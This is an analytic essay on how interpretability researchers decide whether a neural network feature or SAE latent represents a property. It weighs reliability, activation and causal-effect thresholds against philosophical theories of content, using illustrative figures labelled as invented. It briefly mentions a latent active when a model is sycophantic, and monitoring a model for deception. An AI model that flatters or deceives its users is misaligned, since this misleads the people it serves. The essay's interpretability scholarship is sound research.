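# When does a neural network feature represent something? Thresholds, degrees and context in attributing content

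## Features, contents and three places where a cutoff can enter

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computations of neural networks. Researchers in the field often report that part of a network represents something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, an error in computer code or the colour blue. If part of a language model represents deception, for instance, an engineer might monitor that part for signs that the model is deceiving its users. But the evidence for such a report is nearly always a matter of degree, so someone has to decide how much is enough. The part is active on most inputs that have the property it is said to represent and on some that lack it, its activity is strong on some inputs and faint on others, and changing it alters the output by a lot or a little.

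### What a feature is

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, from the list before it. A language model has one such vector at every layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). A feature is a component of this internal state that may represent something, and its activation is a number measuring how strongly it is present on a given input. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several kinds of object called features, including single neurons, directions and the components of circuits.

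The simplest candidate for a feature is a neuron, which is one number in the vector, but it is often a poor candidate. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore turned to directions. A direction is a fixed pattern across all the numbers in the vector, and its activation is how far the vector points along that pattern (the dot product of the two). One explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap slightly. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats this as a hypothesis that has not yet been established for large language models.

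There are two common ways to find a direction. A researcher who already has a property in mind can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activation vector; the weights of a linear probe are themselves a direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such list of properties. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent, with its own activation on each input. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. Writing $x$ for the activation vector halfway through the model, their SAE computes

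$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot x + c_i).$$

Here $F$ is the number of latents, $d_i$ is the dictionary direction of latent $i$, $f_i(x)$ is its activation, and $b$ is a constant vector. The SAE computes $f_i(x)$ by taking the dot product of $x$ with a learned vector $e_i$, adding a learned offset $c_i$, and replacing any negative result with zero. Training reduces the sum of two terms, the squared distance between $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and a penalty $\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i \rVert$. The penalty pushes most activations to zero. The largest dictionary had about 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 of them were active on a given token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in $x$.

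The boundary between active and inactive depends partly on a choice by the researchers. It lies at zero, but the offset $c_i$ fixes where zero falls, and training sets that offset under a penalty whose weight $\lambda$ they chose. Some designs learn an explicit cutoff for each latent; *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes one, the JumpReLU SAE. The size of an activation also has no unit outside its SAE, so an activation of 5 is strong or weak only compared with other activations in the same SAE.

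*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that the dictionary is not unique either. One latent may split into several narrower ones, depending on the experimenter's settings. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question whether there is one true decomposition and suggest that different decompositions may suit different purposes. If they are right, any cutoff applies to a unit that the researchers' choices have already shaped.

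### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the internal state that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. On a paper map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, argues that interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for both. Olah and colleagues, whom Williams quotes, wrote in 2020 that early layers contain "features like edge or curve detectors", which places features inside the network. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 of neurons "responding to a single feature", which places features in the image the network is processing.

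*Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic's announcement of a public demonstration, conflates features with their contents when it describes features as "concepts that activate when the model reads relevant text". A combination of neurons activates. It is a further claim that this combination has the bridge as its content, and that claim is the one that needs evidence. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) avoids the confusion by using "feature" for the pattern in the input, and "feature vector" and "feature activation" for what happens inside the network. The opposite convention also works, and it fits talk of neurons and latents better. Under that convention, the feature is the vehicle and the property is what it may represent.

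Distinguishing a vehicle from its content helps to identify which is in doubt in a particular case. Templeton and colleagues found a latent that was active on a misspelt variable name in a piece of Python code. They knew the vehicle, which was one numbered entry in a dictionary of about a million, but had to check other inputs to work out its content. The latent was also active on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It was inactive on the same misspelling in English prose, which ruled out typing errors in general. Because it was active on division by zero and invalid function arguments too, the team concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code.

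Even when a feature's activity closely matches a property, its content can remain uncertain. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses another of the team's latents, which is active when the model is being sycophantic. A system can flatter people without having a concept of flattery, so the latent may correlate with the model's sycophantic behaviour without representing sycophancy as such. The vehicle can also be in doubt. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may be only one of several structures in the model associated with refusal.

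### Three cutoffs

Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure whose activation is "predictive of, and causally relevant to" a concept. Their example is a neuron for blue, whose activation is large whenever the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. Manipulating that activation can shift the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts. This is a sensible description of an ideal case, but it involves three separate quantities, and real features fall short of the ideal on all of them.

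The word "whenever" leaves a cutoff unstated, namely how reliably a feature must track a property, over many inputs, before that property counts as its content. This cutoff applies to the feature in general. Templeton and colleagues gathered relevant evidence for a latent that they named after the Golden Gate Bridge. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score how well the text at roughly 1,000 of the latent's activations matched the proposed description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). When they plotted the scores by activation level, text with strong activations matched the description well, and the match loosened as activation fell. How good the scores must be for the name to be correct is a separate decision.

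Calling an activation "large" assumes an activation cutoff, the level above which a feature counts as active on one input. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) sets this cutoff explicitly to measure how common each latent is. It pools every positive activation in an SAE, across all latents and inputs, and takes the median. A latent counts as active on an input only if its activation there exceeds that median. This is a reasonable way to screen out faint activity, but it excludes about half of all positive activations by construction, and a latent whose activations are all weak never counts as active.

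The claim about shifting the output needs an effect bar, which sets how much changing a feature must change the network's behaviour before the network counts as using it. Templeton and colleagues tested the code-error latent by clamping it, or holding its activation at a chosen value while the model ran. With the latent at three times its maximum activation, the model produced an invented error message for correct code. With the latent at minus five times its maximum, the model was given code with a bug and predicted the output that the code would have given without the bug. These effects are striking, but the changes to the latent were very large (for the bridge latent, the team used ten times the maximum). An effect bar therefore has to specify how much the feature's activation is changed as well as the size of the effect, because a feature could transform the output at ten times its maximum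 and have no noticeable effect at its normal activations.

The sentence "it represents the bridge above a threshold" is ambiguous. It could mean that the feature has the bridge as its content because it tracks the bridge well enough over many inputs. It could mean that the feature represents the bridge on this particular input because it is active enough here, and perhaps represents nothing on the next. Or it could mean that enough of the network's behaviour depends on the feature. A feature can meet one of these thresholds and miss another. For example, a probe may recover a property almost perfectly from a direction that plays no part in producing the output. Such a direction meets a high threshold for reliability but fails any threshold for effect. A feature that is both reliable and heavily used may also be barely active on a given input.

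The cutoffs also interact. Computing how reliable a feature is when active requires first deciding when it counts as active, so the choice of activation cutoff can determine whether the feature meets the reliability cutoff.

### An invented example

Suppose a researcher runs a language model over 1,000,000 tokens of text, of which 1,000 concern a certain bridge. The figures here are invented. The base rate, the share of all tokens that concern the bridge, is 0.1%. One latent looks like a feature for the bridge, and the researcher counts the tokens on which it is active at three activation cutoffs. Precision is the share of these active tokens that concern the bridge, and recall is the share of the bridge tokens on which the latent is active.

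| Activation above | Active tokens | Of these, about the bridge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 900 | 18% | 90% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 700 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 300 | 294 | 98% | 29% |

The network is the same in every row, but with the cutoff at 0, more than four in five of the active tokens concern something other than the bridge. Anyone who requires a precision of even 50% will then deny that the latent represents the bridge. The best alternative description depends on what the other 4,100 tokens concern, which the counts don't show. If most of them concern other bridges and nearby landmarks, a wider content such as "sights of that city" fits better. If they have nothing in common, the weak activations may be noise.

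With a cutoff of 5, the latent passes almost any test of precision, but it is inactive on 706 of the 1,000 bridge tokens. Its content may then be narrower than the bridge, perhaps covering mentions of the bridge by name but not allusions to it. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that many of their own latents may represent something more specific than the researchers could tell from examples. The description "the bridge" fits most comfortably at a cutoff of 2, where both measures are 70%, but the counts don't establish 2 as the correct cutoff.

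The rows overlap because every token above 5 is also above 2, so separate bands are more informative. Of the 4,000 tokens with a positive activation no higher than 2, 200 concern the bridge, or 5%. Of the 700 tokens above 2 but no higher than 5, 406 do, or 58%. Even an activation in the weakest band is evidence that a token concerns the bridge, since 5% is fifty times the base rate. Still, the typical active token is not about the bridge. The real Golden Gate latent seems to behave similarly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* notes that, by Anthropic's scoring, the median text on which it is active is irrelevant to the bridge.

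Precision also depends on the base rate, which is a property of the text rather than the latent. At a cutoff of 0, the latent is wrongly active on 4,100 of the 999,000 tokens that do not concern the bridge, about 0.4%. In a collection of travel writing where 10% of tokens concern the bridge, the same recall and error rate would raise precision from 18% to 96%. (In real travel writing, other bridges would probably push the error rate up, so the gain would be smaller.) Accuracy does not help either, because if activity is treated as classifying each token, a latent that was never active would be right 99.9% of the time, while this one, at a cutoff of 0, is right 99.58% of the time.

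In practice, recall is the hardest quantity to measure. Templeton and colleagues had difficulty measuring it at scale because it is hard to generate text about a concept in an unbiased way. They did check that their bridge latent was strongly active on the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in various languages. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) proposes instead measuring the probability that a latent is active on texts similar to those already known to activate it. This is close to recall, but it can miss texts that have the property and look unlike the known examples.

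The table does not show whether the network uses the latent. Two networks could produce the same counts even if the latent's direction helps produce sentences about the bridge in one and nothing downstream depends on it in the other.

There are four main views of what gives the latent its content. The first is that the latent represents the bridge if it tracks the bridge reliably enough, so the answer depends on how much precision and recall one requires. The second is that content is determined by what the network does with the latent. The third is that representation comes in degrees. People who hold this view need not pick a row, since the latent may represent the bridge to some extent, or represent an amount, such as how likely it is that the bridge is the topic. The fourth is that content is relative to a context, so the question has no complete answer until someone specifies the task,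 the range of text or the reader for which the latent is supposed to represent something.

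## The view that a feature represents what it tracks reliably enough

The first view, which philosophers call an informational theory of content, holds that a state represents whatever it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. The view suits interpretability researchers because they can measure how well a latent tracks a property by running the network and counting, without first working out what the rest of the network does with the latent. But they have to decide how good the tracking must be for the latent to represent the property.

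### Dretske's condition

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the strictest answer in 1981, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. A signal $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$ when

$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1,$$

where $k$ stands for what the receiver already knows. The signal has to make the fact certain, and the fact must not have been certain already.

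Suppes's 1983 commentary *Probability and information* discusses Dretske's two reasons for insisting on certainty. Suppose that a probability of 0.9 were enough, and that a signal gave each of two facts a probability of 0.91. The probability that both hold could be as low as 0.82, so the signal would carry each piece of information but not the two together. The second reason is that Dretske wanted to keep what he called the xerox principle, that if $c$ carries the information that $b$, and $b$ carries the information that $a$, then $c$ carries the information that $a$. With a probability of 0.9 at each link, the probability at the end of the chain may be only 0.81.

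Suppes accepts both consequences, because conclusions that rest on many uncertain premises are less certain than the premises, and copies of copies do decay. He also criticises an example from Loewer's 1982 review of Dretske's book, in which the click of a Geiger counter makes it certain that an alpha particle was emitted. Every real counter misses some particles and gives some false alarms, so by Dretske's standard its clicks carry no information about particles, which Suppes finds absurd. The same problem arises for neural network features. Even at the highest activation cutoff, the invented bridge latent had a precision of 98%, so by Dretske's standard it would not carry the information that a token concerns the bridge.

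The condition's worse defect as a theory of content is that it leaves no room for error. A state misrepresents when its content is false of the input. If a state can have a content only when that content is certain to be true, it can never misrepresent. Artiga and Sebastián note in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that Dretske saw the problem and proposed requiring the condition only during a learning period, after which the state would keep its content even when something else triggered it. They report wide agreement that the same difficulties reappear within the learning period.

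Trying to find a content that does meet the condition leads to the disjunction problem. Artiga and Sebastián imagine a population of neurons, DOG, that is active in response to dogs but sometimes also to wolves and fat cats. When DOG is active, it is not certain that a dog is present. But if nothing else activates these neurons, it is certain that the animal is a dog, a wolf or a fat cat. The content of DOG then becomes "dog, wolf or fat cat", so its response to a fat cat, which looked like a mistake, is correct. Adding the cause of any apparent error to the disjunction can make that error disappear in the same way.

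### Accepting a lower probability

An obvious fix is to set the required probability below 1, which, as Artiga and Sebastián observe, leaves room for some error. Their example is a theory on which a state $R$ represents $S$ only if $P(R \mid S) \geq 0.8$. This probability is recall, whereas Dretske's is $P(S \mid R)$, which is precision.

A threshold on precision or recall alone is too weak. A feature that is active on every token has perfect recall for every property. A precision threshold can't favour "dog" over "dog, wolf or fat cat", because the wider content is true whenever the narrower one is, so its precision is at least as high. Requiring both can rule out the wider content. If DOG responds to nearly all dogs but to few of the many wolves and fat cats, the wider content meets the precision threshold but not the recall threshold. The repair therefore solves some cases of the disjunction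 problem if the theory sets both thresholds.

The lowest possible threshold is any positive correlation. Sober, Shapiro and Roche, in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, consider a theory on which a belief has a proposition as its content precisely when the two are positively correlated. Beliefs can then be false, because the correlation need not be perfect. The invented latent easily meets this threshold for the bridge, since 18% of the tokens that activate it concern the bridge, against 0.1% of all tokens. But it would probably also meet it for suspension cables, tourism and California. Sober and colleagues use natural selection to help choose between contents, and identify circumstances in which it favours a belief with content X over one with content X-or-Y.

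### Harding's Information criterion

The most careful version of the view for neural networks comes from Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. Let $Z$ be the label an input has for some property (noun or verb, say, or bridge or not), and let $h$ be the activation vector at a chosen place in the network. The entropy $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the activations:

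$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z).$$

The conditional entropy $H(Z \mid h)$ is the average uncertainty about the property $Z$ that remains once the activations $h are known. The mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty, $I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$. On Harding's Information criterion, the activations bear information about the property when $I(Z;h)$ is "sufficiently high". The vehicle is the whole pattern of activations across the inputs of a task. A single activation vector is a constant, so it can't reduce uncertainty and has no mutual information with anything.

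Nobody can compute $H(Z \mid h)$ directly for a vector of thousands of numbers, so Harding uses a probe. The probe takes in $h$ and gives each label a probability $q(z \mid h)$. Its cross-entropy loss $L$ is the average of $-\log_2 q$ for the correct label, and Harding counts the probe as successful if its loss on unseen inputs is below some threshold. The expected loss splits into two parts:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(Z \mid h)\big] = H(Z \mid h) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid h)\big)\big].$$

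The last term, an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so $L \geq H(Z \mid h)$, and therefore

$$I(Z;h) \geq H(Z) - L.$$

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) credits Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) with decomposing a probe's loss into label entropy, mutual information and the probe's own error. A poor probe can therefore understate the information in the activations, but it can't overstate it except through sampling error in the measured loss.

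Suppose a probe has a loss of 0.3 bits. If the property is true of half the inputs, then $H(Z) = 1$ bit and the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about it. If the property is true of 1% of inputs, $H(Z)$ is only about 0.08 bits, so the bound is $0.08 - 0.3 = -0.22$ bits. Mutual information is never negative, so this bound is uninformative. A probe that ignores the activations and gives every input a 1% chance of having the property has a loss of about 0.08 bits, so it would pass a threshold of 0.3.

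Harding notes that the amount of information a successful probe guarantees depends on $H(Z)$, the initial uncertainty about the property. So the loss threshold has to change with the property. One remedy is to measure the share of that uncertainty the probe removes, $(H(Z) - L)/H(Z)$. To guarantee a share of 70% for the property that holds for 1% of inputs, the loss must be no higher than about 0.024 bits.

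This measure also ranks the cutoffs for the invented bridge latent differently than precision did. Treated as simply on or off, the latent removes 57% of the uncertainty about the bridge at an activation cutoff of 0, 58% at 2 and 26% at 5. Precision at those cutoffs was 18%, 70% and 98%. With no cutoff and the four activation bands kept separate, the latent removes 71%. The informational view therefore doesn't need an activation cutoff, and imposing one loses information, but the view still needs a threshold for reliability.

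### Denotation and readout

Allen (2021), in *Neural Networks and Denotation*, gives a definition close to Harding's but with an explicit threshold. A set of neurons denotes a property "with threshold t" if some second network, given only those neurons' activations, predicts the property with performance above $t$. The same neurons may denote several properties, each with its own threshold. Allen does not specify the measure of performance, and the paper's experiments show that much depends on this choice.

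Allen trained a small network to choose which chess piece to move, then trained observer networks to read three properties of the board from its activations. The table gives the test results for the simplest observer, which is linear. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The scores in the columns for constant answers follow from the share of boards with each property.

| Property | Share of boards | Accuracy | Accuracy of the best constant answer | F1 | F1 of always answering yes |
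|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White is ahead in material | 76% | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| White is in check | 4.7% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| White lacks the material to win | 0.06% | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.0014 | 0.0012 |

All three properties pass an accuracy threshold of 0.75. Allen rightly concludes from the F1 scores that the observers predict the two rare properties poorly, but says that even a linear model can predict material advantage with high accuracy. The comparison with constant answers suggests that the linear observer learned almost nothing about that property either. A larger, convolutional observer did somewhat better, with an accuracy of 0.81 on material advantage and F1 scores of 0.15 and 0.13 on the two rare properties. So the activations probably carry some information about all three properties, but a threshold on raw performance is a poor way to show it.

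Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) seem to use no threshold in *Readout Representation*. They fix a readout procedure $\pi$, which extracts a signal from a network's or a brain's internal state, and say that a state $h$ represents a signal $s$ if and only if $s = \pi(h)$. This definition doesn't depend on what caused the state, so error is easy to describe. If someone looks at a rope and the readout from their visual cortex is "snake", the state misrepresents the rope as a snake.

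This definition requires an exact match between content and readout but very little reliability from the readout. To exclude trivial cases, Onoo and colleagues require only that the system be right about two inputs whose true signals differ. A readout that was right about two such inputs and wrong about a million others would meet this requirement. In their experiments, they reintroduce a threshold. They count an image as recovered if the reconstruction is within a correlation distance (one minus the correlation) of 0.1 from the original, and a text as recovered if fewer than 30% of its tokens differ. By this standard, many internal states represent the same picture. In the lower and middle layers of VGG19, an image-recognition network, they could still recover images after adding enough noise to move the activations a correlation distance of 0.7 from their original values.

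### Where to put the bar

There is no mathematical reason to prefer one value of the loss, the mutual information or $t$ over another. A critic can object that if a latent really does represent the bridge, that fact shouldn't depend on whether a researcher chose 60% or 70%. Harding replies that the evidence for a representational claim comes in degrees, and that how much is enough depends on "our explanatory interests". Someone screening a model for deception might accept many false alarms to avoid a miss, while someone explaining a particular grammatical mistake might not.

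This seems right as advice on when to publish a claim, but it is less satisfying as an account of content. The physicists Suppes has in mind report their counter's efficiency, but they don't decide what a click means by checking whether that efficiency exceeds some threshold. They know a click means "alpha particle" because they built the counter to detect alpha particles, and they use the efficiency to judge how far to trust it. Nobody built the bridge latent to detect the bridge, so a researcher who uses reliability to settle what the latent means is using it to answer a question the physicists answer from the counter's design.

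### Correlated properties

Wherever the reliability threshold is set, a feature may track many properties well enough to meet it. Artiga and Sebastián point out that activity in the eye's photoreceptors raises the probability that light is striking the retina, that it is sunny, that the subject is awake and that the shops are open. Language is full of such correlations. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe that predicts grammatical category from a language model's activations. The probe may rely mainly on information about which word is present, and succeed because particular words tend to belong to particular categories. Harding allows that when nobody can separate two correlated properties, it may be genuinely indeterminate which of them the activations represent.

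Some informational theorists have a bolder reply, which also promises to remove the bar. They say that a state represents the property it tracks best. Marius Usher set out a version in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), and Artiga and Sebastián put it as two conditions. A state $R_i$ represents $S_i$ if, for every other thing $S_j$ and every other state $R_j$,

$$P(R_i \mid S_i) > P(R_i \mid S_j) \quad\text{and}\quad P(S_i \mid R_i) > P(S_i \mid R_j).$$

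Under the first condition, DOG represents dogs because dogs activate it more reliably than wolves or fat cats do. The second compares DOG with other states. A population called MAMMAL may respond to dogs too, but a dog is more likely to be present when DOG is active than when MAMMAL is, so DOG is the state that represents dogs. Both conditions compare probabilities without setting a minimum. Chris Eliasmith similarly takes the content of a neural response to be whichever of its causes has the highest statistical dependence with it across all stimulus conditions. *Greatest surprise reduction semantics* (Weissglass 2020) offers another solution of this general kind.

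Choosing the best-tracked property allows for occasional errors without disjunctive contents. Artiga and Sebastián argue that it still gives the wrong answer when errors are frequent. Droneflies are harmless insects that look like honeybees. Suppose that a predator's brain state occurs in 60% of its encounters with either insect. The first comparison is then a tie, so the state represents neither. If bees evolved to look a little less like typical bees, the state would track droneflies better and so would represent them. But the predator avoids whatever sets off this state, which makes little sense unless the state means something like "bee" or "danger".

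They add that such theories would let someone change the content of an animal's mental state by killing bees. That objection works against a rule that assigns content according to which insect is more often present when the state occurs. It doesn't apply to Usher's first condition, because $P(R \mid \text{bee})$ stays the same however few bees are left. In a later *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, Usher argues that theories based on biological function have their own difficulties, and that a statistical theory is closer to how neuroscientists work. But the main example is still a valid objection, because the predator's avoidance is evidence about content that the probabilities leave out.

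Artiga and Sebastián's second objection is more troublesome for artificial networks. A state usually has a stronger statistical dependence on its nearby causes than on distant ones. Neurons we take to represent faces correlate better with things that look like faces than with faces, and better still with activity earlier in the visual system. In a neural network this is guaranteed, because a latent's activation is a fixed function of the activation vector, which is a fixed function of the text. The probability that the bridge latent is active is 1 given any particular passage that activates it, but 0.9 given that the text is about the bridge. Each of these passages therefore ranks above the bridge under the first condition, and because the passages tie with one another, nothing satisfies the condition.

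Comparing mutual information averaged over all inputs would exclude single passages, which are so rare that a latent can carry hardly any information about them. But it would also favour common properties, because there is more uncertainty about them to remove. Eliasmith's remedy is to exclude any candidate related to the state by a computation inside the system. Artiga and Sebastián object that this excludes too much, since some brain states do represent other brain states, and that it leaves in nearby external causes such as photons. Restricting the candidates to topics that people care about would give the intended answer, but that answer would then depend largely on the choice of candidates, which is as open to dispute as the choice of a threshold.

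The second condition is awkward too, because it allows only one state to represent each thing, although vision and hearing may both represent the path of the same moving object. If there were two latents for the bridge, only the one with the higher score could represent it, and if their scores tied exactly, neither could. Robert Rupert, who defends a related theory, faced the parallel problem of one term with several referents. He allowed this when the highest success rates are "equal or roughly equal" and the gap below them is "substantial". Similar wording could admit the second latent, but someone would have to decide how close counts as roughly equal, which would reintroduce a threshold.

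### Powerful probes

The remaining objection is that a probe's success may reflect what the probe can compute more than what the network represents. A network's early activations $h$ often preserve nearly everything in the input. If they preserve all of it, then $H(Z \mid h) = 0$ and $I(Z;h) = H(Z)$ for any property $Z$ fixed by the input. Every such property then meets any threshold for the share of uncertainty removed, and a probe with enough capacity and training data will show that it does.

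Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks for probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied probes that predicted part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. In the matching control task, every distinct word received one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept it wherever it occurred. Grammatical knowledge doesn't help with these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

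A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so it could learn arbitrary labels nearly as well as real ones. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point. Dropout, then the most popular way of restraining such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

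The choice of measure could also change which layer we conclude better represents parts of speech. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer gives easier access to the identity of the word.

Later researchers have adapted controls to the particular shortcuts they were worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an internal state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes at the layers in the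 main analysis scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model has already seen a benchmark, adds a different kind of control, the best classifier one can build from surface differences between the two sets of test items.

Control tasks have limits too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probing method, which reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags. By Hewitt and Liang's measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe itself. High selectivity isn't conclusive either. Barez and colleagues take it to indicate that a representation genuinely encodes the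 target property, but a probe that relies on a correlated property could also be selective, as long as the correlation holds for new words. Using selectivity as evidence also requires choosing a threshold for it.

Researchers also disagree about whether probes should be simple. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that a more powerful probe may give a better estimate of whether information is present, while a linear probe tests only whether a linear reader can extract it. Read literally, Harding's criterion requires only that the information be present, and whole activation vectors will nearly always meet it. Limiting the probe makes the criterion harder to meet, but the result then depends on the kind of reader chosen. This objection is much weaker against claims about a single latent, because one number can't preserve a whole passage of text, and a probe that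 only checks whether that number is above a cutoff can memorise almost nothing. The informational view is therefore more plausible for latents and neurons than for the vectors that contain them.

Even if a latent passes all these tests, the network might not use the information it carries. Artiga and Sebastián observe that any state with causes and effects carries information about them, and few people want to say that all such states are representations. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, try to use information theory to distinguish the states that are. A camera's internal states match the scene in front of it, but only repeat what came through the lens. Marstaller and colleagues therefore count only the information that internal states carry about the environment beyond what is in the sensors at the time. This works for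 their simulated agents, which had to remember which way a block was falling. It works less well for a language model, because its activations are a fixed function of the text. The measure is zero for every feature if the whole text counts as the sensor state. If only the current token counts, anything the model retains from earlier tokens qualifies, even if nothing later in the network depends on it. Harding therefore treats information as only one of three criteria, and adds that the system must use the information and that the state must be able to misrepresent.

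## The view that use by the network settles content

On the second view, a state's content depends on what the state is for and on what the rest of the system does with it. Reliability matters less, because a signal can be useful even if it is usually wrong. The philosopher Ruth Millikan gave the example of a beaver that slaps the water with its tail, which makes other beavers dive for safety. A slap means danger even if most slaps are false alarms, because diving helps beavers only when there is danger, and that benefit explains why they respond to slaps by diving.

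Such a signal could be wrong most of the time and still be useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a beaver loses one unit of food by diving and the equivalent of 100 units by staying put when a predator is near. Diving is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a predator is above 1%. If that chance is normally 0.1% and a slap raises it to 5%, the beaver benefits from diving at every slap, although 95% of slaps are false alarms. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about an internal state with the content "a predator is nearby". Some creatures may benefit if this state errs towards false positives, since fleeing from nothing does much less harm than failing to flee from a predator.

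The same reasoning applies to the predator that avoids both bees and droneflies. Avoiding them is useful because bees sting, so the state that causes the avoidance means something like "stinging insect", however many droneflies trigger it. The wider content "bee or dronefly" would make every response correct, but droneflies don't help explain why the response is useful.

Nicholas Shea's 2018 account gives correlation a larger role. As Harding summarises it, a component represents a property when it carries correlational information about that property that helps explain how the system performs a "task function", a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. The correlation must also hold for a single underlying reason, which excludes coincidences. The bridge latent correlates with tourism as well as with the bridge, but on Shea's account the correlation with tourism matters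 only if it helps explain how the model succeeds at its task.

A language model's task is not always obvious. Developers train a model to predict text and then tune it with other objectives, and users ask it to do things that nobody trained it to do. Harding notes it is unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt counts as the kind of stabilising process Shea requires, and avoids the question by stipulating a task.

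In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) objects that Shea ties representation too closely to success. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but they still have a map. Yetman therefore requires a representation to enable robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that small changes in circumstances don't disrupt, whether or not it succeeds. This seems right about maps, but someone made the map to help people find their way before anyone misused it. The states of a neural network have no such maker, and training would tend to remove a state that only caused failures. Past success is therefore probably the best guide to what a state in a network is for.

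### Information, usability and actual use

Baker and colleagues sort how neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers talk about representation into three levels. At Level 1, a state represents anything it carries information about. At Level 2, the information must also be useful for the system's goals, or in a format the system could use, or both. The retina's output carries useful information about which object is in view, but the brain needs a lot of further processing to extract it. When a rat looks for food in a maze, the texture of the walls could be easy to decode from its brain activity but irrelevant to its search. At Level 3, the state must actually affect later processing or behaviour.

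These levels require different evidence. Decoding the presence of a face from activity in the fusiform face area, a region of the visual system, supports a claim at Level 2. For Level 3, Baker and colleagues cite evidence that electrical stimulation of this area produces face-like percepts, and that damage to it impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities.

What counts as an error also changes with the level. A person wearing prism glasses that flip the image may reach to the left for an object on the right. Their visual system carries as much information as before, so there is no misrepresentation at Level 1. Level 2 adds a task, which makes misrepresentation possible. A state whose task is to help identify other people misrepresents an electrical outlet if it responds to the outlet as it does to a face. At Level 3, a state misrepresents when it makes the system act as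 if something were there that isn't. Baker and colleagues distinguish this from misuse, in which a state carries the right information but later processing handles it wrongly. They suggest that the prism glasses may be a case of misuse.

They don't claim that any one level is correct, because different projects need different levels. An engineer who only wants to monitor a model for deception could work at Level 2, since a monitor can read information that has no effect on the model's output. But explaining the deception, or preventing it by changing the model's internal state, requires evidence at Level 3.

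Evidence of a causal role doesn't settle content by itself. In frogs, for example, moving dark spots excite a brain region called the optic tectum, which helps control how the animal catches prey. Baker and colleagues note that researchers have known this for decades but still disagree about what the activity represents. If having an effect were enough for representation, nearly every state in a network would qualify. William Ramsey complained in 2017 that the representational theory of mind was turning into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind", which he considered vacuous.

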